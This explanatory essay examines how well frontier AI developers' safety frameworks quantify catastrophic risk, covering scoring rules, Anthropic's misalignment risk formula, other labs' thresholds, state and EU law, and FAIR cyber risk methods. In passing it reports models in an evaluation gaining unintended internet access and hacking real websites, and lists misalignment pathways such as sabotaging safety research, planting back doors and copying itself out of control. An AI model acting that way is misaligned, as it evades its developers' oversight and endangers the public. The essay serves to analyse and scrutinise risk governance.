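# How well calibrated are the quantitative risk estimates in frontier AI safety frameworks?

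## What a risk estimate says and what makes it calibrated

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of advanced AI models sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy as of December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine of the twelve policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical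 or biological weapons.

A threshold describes a model, but not how many people would try to misuse it, how often safeguards would stop them, or how much harm the rest would do. Anthropic addresses these questions in risk reports on its current models and safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a report every three to six months, in which it must assess the catastrophic risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

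Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rates the risk of sabotage by the company's models as "very low but not negligible", and gives the same rating to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It rates the risk from automated research as "very low" and that from novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary attaches no probability to any of these ratings. An earlier pilot report also used "very low but not negligible", and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that contribute to later catastrophes. This explanation doesn't give a probability either, so "very low" could mean one chance in a hundred a year or one in a hundred thousand, and nobody can compare the rating with what later happens without knowing which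 is meant.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to quantify risk. Decision-makers can use numbers to rank scenarios and to find the step in a scenario where AI adds most to the harm, which is where a safeguard is worth most. Analysts can break a number into factors, compare the factors with experiments and incident records, and attach a range to the result. Numbers also help in weighing risk against benefit. Their absence from that comparison is most awkward for Anthropic, whose February report concludes that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". Without numbers, a reader can't tell how much smaller the benefits would have to be for the test to fail. The paper also warns of "quantitative bias", the habit of giving a figure extra weight because it looks precise, even when its accuracy is doubtful.

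### Risk as a distribution of losses

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm. A single scenario has one probability and one severity. Over a year, though, an AI service could cause anything from no harm to a disaster, so its risk is a distribution that gives the probability of each possible loss. The table shows such a distribution for an imaginary service, with invented figures.

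| Loss in the year | Probability | Probability × loss | Probability of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0 | 10% |
| $10 million | 8% | $0.8 million | 2% |
| $100 million | 1.9% | $1.9 million | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | $10 million | 0 |
| All outcomes | 100% | $12.7 million | |

The expected loss is the sum of the third column, $12.7 million. It is the average over many imagined repetitions of the year, and no year in the table has exactly that loss. Plotting the last column against the first gives the loss exceedance curve, S(x) = P(L > x), which is the probability that the year's loss L is larger than x.

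The curve contains all the information in the table. Its drop at $100 million, from 2% to 0.1%, is the 1.9% probability of that loss. The area under the curve is the expected loss, which in millions of dollars is 0.10 × 10 + 0.02 × 90 + 0.001 × 9,900 = 12.7. The expected loss alone does not determine the curve, because a service that cost its owner exactly $12.7 million every year would have the same expected loss and no chance of a larger one. The expected loss also depends heavily on the probability of the $10 billion loss, which is the least certain entry. If that probability were one in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand, the expected loss would fall to $3.7 million.

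Anthropic reasons in these terms without giving the numbers needed to calculate the risk. In a footnote to its February report, it works through a case in which AI sabotage raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, so the expected harm from sabotage is about half the expected harm from the catastrophe, but it doesn't estimate the harm from the catastrophe. In its August report, Anthropic defines the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developer would reject, as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. It splits that harm into the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the harm if it does, and the fraction that gets past the safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, calls this definition an "accounting identity" in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He accepts it as true but says he doesn't know how to do the sum.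 The definition is still somewhat useful because it shows critics which factors to ask about, but it can't produce a number when the factors are described only in words such as "low" and "somewhat likely".

### Calibration, resolution and scores

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance happen. Resolution is how well their probabilities separate the events that happen from those that do not. A forecaster can have either without the other, as an invented contest shows.

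Suppose three forecasters answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, and five of the ten events happen. The flat forecaster gives every event 50%. The modest forecaster sorts the events into two groups of five, giving 80% to each event in the first group and 20% to each in the second. Four events in the first group happen, and one in the second. The overconfident forecaster uses the same groups but gives 99% and 1%. The flat forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so the forecasts don't help anyone choose which of the ten events to prepare for. The overconfident forecaster has as much resolution as the modest one but is poorly calibrated, since only 80% of the events given a 99% chance happened.

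The Brier score combines both qualities in one figure. It is the mean of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The modest forecaster favored the correct outcome eight times, scoring 0.2² = 0.04 each time, and the wrong outcome twice, scoring 0.8² = 0.64 each time, for a mean of 0.160. The overconfident forecaster scored almost 0 on each of the eight successes and 0.98 on each of the two failures, for a mean of 0.196. The flat forecaster scored 0.250.

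In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to take such a score apart, and *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) credits him with the first decomposition of this kind. The Brier score equals calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term for how uncertain the events were to begin with:

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency that followed it. For the overconfident forecaster it is (0.99 − 0.80)² = 0.036, and for the other two it is zero.
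- Resolution is the average squared gap between the frequency in each group and the overall frequency. It is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 for both forecasters who sorted the events, and zero for the flat one.
- The uncertainty term is the overall frequency times its complement, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and is the same for everyone.

The overconfident forecaster's score is therefore 0.036 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.196, which is worse than the modest forecaster's entirely because of calibration error.

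The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) traces it to a proposal by Good in 1952. In the form where lower is better, it is the mean of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The modest forecaster scores 0.50, the flat one 0.69 and the overconfident one 0.93, so the overconfident forecaster now does worse than the flat one, after beating it under the Brier score. If an event happens, a 1% forecast scores 0.98 under the Brier score and a forecast of one in ten thousand scores 1.00, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. This matters for catastrophe estimates, which can differ from one another by factors of a hundred, because differences that almost disappear under the Brier score remain visible under the logarithmic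 score.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Glenn Brier remarked when he proposed his score that nobody could "game" it. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p has an expected Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q.

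### The single forecast

Ten questions are enough to discredit the overconfident forecaster, because if those probabilities of 99% and 1% had been right, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 0.4%. But they are too few to tell whether the modest forecaster should have said 80% or 90%. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of forecasting research, describes calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, so it applies to a set of forecasts and not to a single probability.

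A developer's estimate of catastrophic risk is hard to check because it is a single forecast of an event that should almost never happen. Suppose one developer puts the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. If no catastrophe occurs, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, both nearly perfect, and the evidence favours the lower estimate by only 1.009 to 1. After ten years without a catastrophe, the ratio is about 1.09 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by ten to one, but the safeguards exist to prevent one. Scoring also does little to discourage developers from understating risk. A developer that believed the risk was 1% but published 0.1% would expect to worsen its Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)², which is less than 0.0001.

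Pooling forecasts is of limited help in checking calibration. If a hundred independent risks were each correctly estimated at one in a thousand, the expected number of events would be only 0.1. One company's estimates are also far from independent, because they rest on the same evaluations and monitoring. And when a developer finds a high risk, it adds safeguards to reduce it, so the original estimate may have been right even if no harm follows. Touzet and colleagues observe that methods based on long-run frequencies often do not apply to events this rare, and they recommend treating the probabilities as degrees of belief and revising them as evidence comes in. This is a sound way to make an estimate, but it gives outsiders no observed frequency to check it against.

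### What a reader can check instead

A reader who cannot score the final estimate against outcomes can still examine its inputs, the intermediate predictions, the reasoning, and the direction of later revisions.

The inputs are quantities such as the number of people who might attempt an attack, or the uplift a model gives them, meaning the increase in their success, speed or reach. Some of these are measurable. Touzet and colleagues stress that a capability score is only an input, because it measures what a model can do, not how often harm follows. Outsiders also depend on the developer for many inputs. GovAI welcomes Anthropic's risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

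Intermediate predictions concern events on the way to a catastrophe, which can be frequent enough to count. Anthropic claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic harm from misalignment it already knows about "is likely to be mitigated", partly because a model would have to plan so much that monitoring would catch it at least once. This implies a testable prediction about how well Anthropic notices unwanted behaviour. As evidence against it, thezvi cites an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only in a later review, which it began after events at OpenAI. The episode was not a catastrophe and does not refute the conclusion that risk is low, but it counts against the premise that Anthropic would notice unwanted behaviour.

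Reviewers can inspect the reasoning behind a risk estimate even when no event ever tests it. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, then wrote an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. Reviewers can judge how well an argument supports its conclusion, but this doesn't settle whether the conclusion is true, since a weak argument can still reach a correct conclusion.

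A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their own revisions. Upward and downward changes, weighted by size, should balance over time, so a long run of increases suggests that the earlier estimates were too low. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Anthropic's stated reason was greater uncertainty. One increase is too few to show a pattern, and the two ratings concern different models. The February analysis centred on Claude Opus 4.6, and the August one on the newer Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The higher rating may therefore reflect the change of models rather than a correction of the February estimate.

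Cyber risk quantification, whose best-known methods are FAIR and cyber value-at-risk, is an apt comparison because its practitioners also face sparse data, losses that victims conceal, changing technology and adaptive attackers. Touzet and colleagues note that an attacker learns from failed attempts, so a model that treats attempts as independent will understate the chance of an eventual breach. The fields differ in that thousands of firms suffer cyber losses every year, mostly small ones, so cyber forecasters have past losses to count.

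## What the laboratories state about probability and severity

The developers' safety frameworks contain few numerical estimates of AI catastrophe to check. Most of the numbers in them describe how a model performs or how bad a catastrophe would be. The probability of a catastrophe appears only in words, or not at all.

### Five frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with 2025 versions of the frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which develops the Grok models. Each row describes only the version it names, because developers revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

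| Developer and version | Severity of harm | Probability of harm | Numerical cut-off for a model | Main trigger for safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | COVID-19 as the yardstick for novel weapons | None | AI progress at twice its earlier rate | Capability thresholds |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None | None | Capability thresholds |
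| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Severe scale", without a figure | None | None | Capability thresholds |
| Meta, February 2025 | Catastrophic outcomes described in words | None | None | Whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | In words only | Two benchmark scores | Benchmark cut-offs |

OpenAI gives the clearest severity figure. It rates a model "high" in biology if the model could meaningfully help novices make known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company decides what is sufficient and doesn't state a probability.

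Google DeepMind defines some of its thresholds as uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". An analyst could in principle calculate this, but would need to know how many deaths or dollars count as severe. Meta's test depends on what other tools exist. If two companies released equally capable models, each could argue that its model enabled nothing the other's did not, even though the public faced more risk than before. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

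xAI will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than one in twenty queries on restricted subjects, and lies less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Both figures are frequencies, so outsiders with access to the tests could check them, but neither is a probability of harm. A malicious user can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who made twenty attempts would succeed at least once 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the model refused the same queries every time, further attempts would achieve nothing. A model could pass xAI's cut-off in either case.

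Anthropic is most exact about its threshold for automated research, in which AI systems help build better AI systems faster. One way a model can cross the threshold is if automation doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubled progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about 81-fold. The example leaves less room to argue later about what doubling meant, but the threshold measures the speed of research rather than the harm that might follow.

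Anthropic measures the severity of novel chemical and biological weapons against COVID-19. Its February threshold covered weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The July version also covers events comparable to COVID-19, so more events fall within the threshold. But Anthropic narrowed the threshold by requiring more of the model, which once had only to help attackers significantly and must now be able to replace experts so scarce that only hundreds may exist. thezvi considers replacing these experts a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will look at no other.

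Neither version gives a probability. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, which compares two probabilities without stating either. It's also unclear whether "significantly" refers to the ratio or the difference. A rise from one in a million to two in a million doubles the risk, while a rise from 10% to 11% increases it by only a tenth but adds ten thousand times as much risk in absolute terms.

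In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) says that risk reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", although the reports' conclusions are given in words. In February, Anthropic also committed to assessing, for each threat, both the risk its models add to the risk from other developers and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. These could differ greatly, since a model may add little risk when many others are available, even if the industry as a whole is dangerous. The summary gives a single rating for each threat.

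### How far companies state a tolerance

Risk tolerance is the maximum risk a company will accept. Stelling and colleagues want companies to express it as a probability and severity of harm, for two reasons. A company that states no tolerance still chooses one when it decides which safeguards are enough, but outsiders can't examine the choice. A stated tolerance also lets outsiders notice if the company later relaxes its standards. Stelling and colleagues also want companies to turn the tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds, so that once a model reaches a given score on a dangerous task, its safeguards must reach a given level of effectiveness. The company should then analyze how harm could occur and show why meeting the safeguard threshold keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance.

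A study by the nonprofit SaferAI judged twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. In SaferAI's public ratings, a company earns some credit for describing its tolerance in words for every risk, more for attaching probabilities to the scenarios it describes, and still more for giving both probability and severity as numbers.

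Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes tolerance. Companies therefore have less to learn from one another about risk analysis, where Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may still be under development.

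The percentages measure how closely the frameworks match a template that some of the study's authors designed. Siméon Campos, one of those authors, was lead author of the proposal that supplied the study's criteria, and his co-author Henry Papadatos also co-wrote the case for quantification by Touzet and colleagues. The template draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking, where companies have had decades to develop such practices, so low scores in a young industry are not surprising. The scores show only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the documents scored predate Anthropic's 2026 policy. Even a reader who rejects the template can see from the documents that the probabilities are missing.

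### Harm figures in law

Legislators have been more willing to specify how much harm they mean. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in one of several listed ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

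The lawmakers put numbers on severity and left probability to phrases such as "foreseeable and material". A severity threshold is still necessary for any later scoring, because it determines which events count. California's threshold is 50 people and OpenAI's is thousands. Anthropic's yardstick for novel weapons is COVID-19, which has killed about seven million people by official counts, or 140,000 times California's figure. If two developers each reported a 1% annual chance of catastrophe, one by California's definition and the other by comparison with COVID-19, the smallest qualifying event would imply 0.5 expected deaths a year for the first and 70,000 for the second.

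Anthropic states that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and that it handles legal definitions such as California's in separate compliance documents. A Californian regulator and a reader of Anthropic's risk reports may therefore see judgements about different sets of events. Companies' own wording still has some legal force under SB 53. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to minimise a risk sufficiently.

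The European Union comes closest to requiring an estimate. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. They may choose the format, so a company could meet its duty to estimate probability with a single adjective, such as the score "moderate", which the code gives as an example. The code's other examples include a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", and a pair of numerical ranges for probability and for damage in euros.

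Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this duty, and Meta declined to sign. GovAI observes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. This may be one reason regulators have not asked for numbers beyond those the companies already produced.

### Anthropic's formula for misalignment risk

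Anthropic's August risk report comes closer to calculating risk than any of the five frameworks. Anthropic defines "covered risk" as the expected harm that gets past its safeguards, comes from misalignment that no person or AI system deliberately engineered, and follows one of eight listed pathways. These include a model sabotaging safety research, planting back doors in code for later models to use, and copying itself out of the company's control.

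Anthropic divides covered risk by the kind of misalignment that causes it:

- Known misalignment is a kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists in its models.
- Unknown severe pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it.
- Unknown severe context-dependent misalignment would appear only under narrower conditions, which testing could plausibly miss.

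Covered risk is then the sum of p × h × u over the three kinds of misalignment, where p is the probability of the misalignment, h is the expected harm if it occurs, and u is the fraction left unmitigated. The table shows what Anthropic gives instead of numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability (p) | Expected harm if it occurs (h) | Fraction unmitigated (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | "Low" | Harm is "likely to be mitigated" |
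| Unknown, severe, pervasive | "Very unlikely" | No rating | Harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | "Low", for probability and harm together | Shares the rating for probability | Harm is "likely to be mitigated" |

The table gives no figure for the harm from severe pervasive misalignment. That harm may well be the largest quantity in the table, because a model with dangerous aims in most of its work would have the most opportunities to act on them. Anthropic relies on the probability being small enough to compensate, but how small it needs to be depends on the harm. "Very unlikely" could describe a probability of 1% or 0.01%. If the harm were a million deaths and safeguards prevented 60% of them, the first probability would mean 4,000 expected deaths and the second would mean 40.

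Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". As thezvi points out, the overall risk must therefore be at least "low", since a sum of harms can't be smaller than any of its parts. Anthropic instead attributes the overall rating's move from "very low" to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Verbal ratings are harder to combine when several arguments support one conclusion. Anthropic rates severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current models' alignment, and "somewhat unlikely" based on its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models and the way it trained the current models. From these four arguments, it concludes that such misalignment is very unlikely. Four moderate arguments can justify a stronger conclusion if they are independent. Suppose the probability started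 at 20%, and each piece of evidence was three times as likely to appear without the misalignment as with it. Four independent pieces would reduce the probability to 0.3%. If all four depended on one assumption and together counted as only one piece, the probability would be 7.7%.

Anthropic's arguments share the assumption that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the oversight Anthropic uses to judge them. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were false. The benefit of having four arguments is therefore somewhere between the two calculations, and the word "very" doesn't indicate where.

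The argument that Anthropic would catch known misalignment, by contrast, depends on every step holding. The model has to make repeated attempts, many of them have to occur where Anthropic monitors, the monitoring has to detect at least one, and staff have to respond before the harm is done. If each step had a 90% chance of holding given the steps before it, all four would hold 66% of the time. At 80% each, all four would hold only 41% of the time, so the conclusion can be unlikely even when each step is likely.

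### Identities and disagreements

thezvi extends his "accounting identity" objection to the split into three kinds and the factoring of each. Any misalignment is either known or unknown, and either pervasive or dependent on context, so the parts add up to the whole whatever the models are like. He grants the factoring on the same terms, "if you could measure these things".

He is right that nobody can measure them at present. Unknown misalignment is especially hard to measure, because a case is no longer unknown once somebody has found and counted it. The formula is an identity, so no event can count against it, although the ratings that Anthropic puts into it could be wrong.

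An identity can still help locate a disagreement, as it does in thezvi's own review. He accepts that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but rejects the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent the harm from it, because he thinks misalignment that had escaped detection would probably escape mitigation too. He therefore disagrees about u for one kind of misalignment, and the formula limits how much that can matter. If Anthropic means that safeguards would prevent 60% of the harm, 40% gets through, and raising this to 100% makes that part of the risk 2.5 times as large. Reading "very unlikely" as 1% rather than 0.01% would make it 100 times as large.

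His argument also implies that rating factors one at a time can mislead. The value of u should be the fraction of harm that would get through if pervasive misalignment existed and Anthropic had missed it. In that case Anthropic would already have been badly wrong about its ability to detect problems, so how well its monitoring handles the problems it does detect would be a poor guide to u.

Two of his other objections concern other parts of the formula. He doesn't accept that the eight pathways are a sufficient list, so he disputes how Anthropic treated the harm it excluded before multiplying. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment, since the relevant context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Moving a case from one category to the other wouldn't change the true total, but it would change the estimate because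 Anthropic supports its ratings for the two categories with different evidence.

### What "unlikely" means to different readers

Verbal estimates of probability can hide disagreement, because people may give the same words different meanings. Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, described an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, his colleagues agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When Kent asked them afterwards what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

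Readers don't reliably adopt the definitions an organisation gives for words such as "very unlikely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines such words for its reports. In experiments published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from those reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. The answers varied widely and were on average closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even among volunteers who had the definitions. A survey in 24 countries, which Budescu and colleagues published in 2014, found the same pattern. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the word. If risk reports have the same effect, readers will tend to take "very unlikely" as a higher probability than the developer intended.

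Elke Weber and Denis Hilton found in 1990 that people interpret the same probability word differently depending on how common and how severe they think the event is. A reader may therefore take "low" to mean a different probability for a pandemic than for a minor software fault.

Organisations that do publish definitions disagree with each other. The table compares the IPCC's scale with the one that US intelligence agencies use.

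| Word | IPCC | US intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |

On the American scale, "very unlikely" would allow a 15% chance that Anthropic's models have severe pervasive misalignment, which is surely not what Anthropic means. If harm is "likely to be mitigated" on the same scale, there is a 20% to 45% chance that it isn't, so the safeguards reduce the expected harm by a factor of about two to five. That is far less than the hundredfold or thousandfold reduction a reader might expect from a long account of monitoring systems.

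Neither scale distinguishes finely among the small probabilities that matter for catastrophes. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%. European drug regulators have to describe uncommon side effects, so their scale is finer at the low end. They call a side effect "rare" if it affects between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 patients, and "very rare" if it affects fewer than one in 10,000.

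Multiplying vague estimates also makes the result vaguer. If "low" meant between 1% and 10%, an illustrative range that Anthropic does not give, two "low" factors would multiply to between 0.01% and 1%, a hundredfold range. Three would multiply to between 0.0001% and 0.1%, a thousandfold range. For a harm, the percentage would have to be a share of some reference catastrophe. Known misalignment has a probability close to one, so it would have two "low" factors if "likely to be mitigated" meant that a low fraction of the harm got through.

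An author who calls 10% "low" for one factor will probably do so for the other two, so uncertainty about the word's meaning does not cancel out when the factors are multiplied. The product is near 0.1% if the author means 10% by "low" and near 0.0001% if the author means 1%. This thousandfold range would be too wide if the three factors varied independently, since a high value for one would often be multiplied by a low value for another. If each could fall anywhere between 1% and 10%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, nine products in ten would lie between about 0.0005% and 0.02%, a range of less than fiftyfold.

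## How FAIR and cyber value-at-risk calculate a loss

Like Anthropic, cyber risk analysts split a risk into factors and multiply them, but they express the factors in numbers rather than words. Banks use FAIR, or Factor Analysis of Information Risk, more than any other approach to quantifying cyber threats, according to *Modelling cyber risk*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. The Open Group, a technology consortium, maintains FAIR as an open standard in two parts. The *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines the factors, and the *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)* describes how to estimate and combine them.

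### From a scenario to a yearly frequency

A FAIR analysis starts with a scenario that specifies who bears the loss, which asset is at risk, who threatens it and what happens. The Open Group advises keeping the scenario narrow. For example, if a thief takes a laptop with customer data on it, the analyst should treat the hardware and the data as separate losses because their costs are so different.

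The table follows an invented scenario in which criminals try to steal a company's customer records.

| Factor | How the analyst obtains it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | Estimate | 20 a year |
| Probability of action | Estimate | 20% |
| Threat event frequency | Contact frequency × probability of action | 4 attempts a year |
| Vulnerability | Probability that an attempt succeeds | 10% |
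| Loss event frequency | Threat event frequency × vulnerability | 0.4 a year |
| Loss magnitude | Primary loss + any secondary loss | Median $200,000, mean $616,000 |
| Expected annual loss | Loss event frequency × mean loss magnitude | $246,000 |

The Open Group recommends starting as high in the tree as good data allow, so analysts don't have to fill in every row. A company with reliable records of past thefts, for example, could estimate the 0.4 directly. The lower factors are useful when a company lacks such records or wants to know what a new safeguard would change.

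A company that has counted both attempts and successes can estimate vulnerability by dividing successes by attempts. Otherwise, the analyst compares the attackers' capability with the strength of the defences, and vulnerability is the probability that capability is greater. FAIR expresses capability and strength as percentiles of the attacker population. Defences at the 90th percentile stop all but the strongest tenth of attackers, so if the criminals are a typical mix, 10% of attempts succeed. If they all come from the strongest fifth, half of their attempts succeed, and the loss event frequency rises from 0.4 to 2 a year. The percentiles are hard to measure. The Open Group points out that engineers can rate a rope by the force it withstands, but security controls have no comparable scale.

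### What counts as a loss

Primary losses follow directly from the event, such as the cost of investigating a theft and restoring systems. Secondary losses arise when customers, regulators or others react, for instance by suing. Not every event causes secondary losses, so the analyst estimates their probability as well as their size. In the example, the mean loss of $616,000 could consist of a primary loss averaging $416,000 and a 25% chance of a secondary loss averaging $800,000.

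FAIR counts only losses to the organization in the scenario, and measures them in money. If criminals use the stolen records to defraud customers, the customers' losses count only to the extent that they cost the company money. An AI developer that counted only its own losses would leave out most of the harm from a pandemic, so it would have to count the public's losses instead.

The Open Group also classes a theft as a threat event, rather than a loss event, until somebody detects it. A company that is bad at detecting thefts will therefore record few loss events, and may estimate a low loss event frequency for the future.

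### From ranges to a loss exceedance curve

The Open Group tells analysts to give ranges that they expect to contain the true value 90% of the time, with a 5% chance of a lower value and a 5% chance of a higher one. To test whether a range is wide enough, the analyst imagines choosing between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the true value falls within the range, and the other pays $1,000 if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An analyst who prefers the wheel should widen the range. The exercise checks whether the range matches the analyst's beliefs, but an overconfident analyst can pass it with much too narrow a range.

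In the example, the analyst is 90% sure that a theft would cost between $17,000 and $2.4 million. A lognormal distribution with a median of $200,000 and a sigma of 1.5 fits this range. Sigma is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss, which follows a bell curve. The mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), or $200,000 × e^1.125 = $616,000. It is about three times the median because a few very expensive thefts raise the average.

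The next step is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer generates thousands of imaginary years. For each year, it draws a random number of thefts from a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady average rate, in this case 0.4 a year. It then draws a cost for each theft from the lognormal distribution and adds up the costs. A full analysis would also draw the number of attempts and the success rate from ranges, but this example holds them fixed.

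The share of simulated years with a loss above each amount gives the loss exceedance curve:

| Loss in the year | Probability of a larger loss |
|---|---|
| $0 | 33% |
| $100,000 | 24% |
| $1 million | 6% |
| $1.19 million | 5% |
| $10 million | 0.2% |

The expected annual loss of $246,000 is more precise than the inputs justify. Under The Open Group's rule, the result of a multiplication should have no more significant digits than its least precise input. The inputs include 4 attempts and 10%, so the company should report about $200,000.

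### What the standard leaves open

The FAIR standard defines the factors and the relations between them, and requires analysts to document their assumptions. The Open Group describes FAIR as "agnostic" about which probability distribution is right and leaves analysts to choose one based on what they know about each factor.

The choice of distribution can change the result considerably. Many analysts use a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line from a minimum to a most likely value and then falls in a straight line to a maximum. An analyst who drew a triangle from $17,000 to $2.4 million, with its peak at $21,000, the most likely loss in the lognormal example, would get an expected annual loss of about $320,000 instead of $246,000. The loss exceeded in one year in twenty would rise from $1.19 million to about $1.7 million. The triangle therefore overstates losses in moderately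 bad years, but it leaves out the worst years because it makes a theft costing more than $2.4 million impossible. Under the lognormal distribution, a theft has a 5% chance of costing more than that.

*Determining the Accuracy of the Triangular and PERT Distributions* compares triangular distributions and PERT distributions, which are smoother, with other distributions that have the same minimum, maximum and most likely value. It reports significant errors for both. Distributions defined by their median tended to fit better, which is a drawback for FAIR because its standard specifies the most likely value.

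Analysts also have to decide whether a frequency of 0.4 allows more than one theft in a year. Under the Poisson assumption it does, and 6% of years have two or more. If theft could happen at most once a year, with a probability of 40%, the expected annual loss would be the same, but the loss exceeded in one year in twenty would fall to $1.12 million.

The standard assumes that the risk factors are independent, which simplifies the arithmetic but can be badly wrong when many companies depend on the same software. An insurer covering 1,000 companies like the one in the example would expect 400 thefts a year. If the thefts were independent, the total would almost always fall between 340 and 460. A flaw in software that all the companies used could push it far higher. Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risk*, describe insurers' fear of such a "cyber hurricane", for example an attack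 on a cloud provider. They also note that reliable data on cyber losses are scarce, so estimates often rely heavily on expert judgement.

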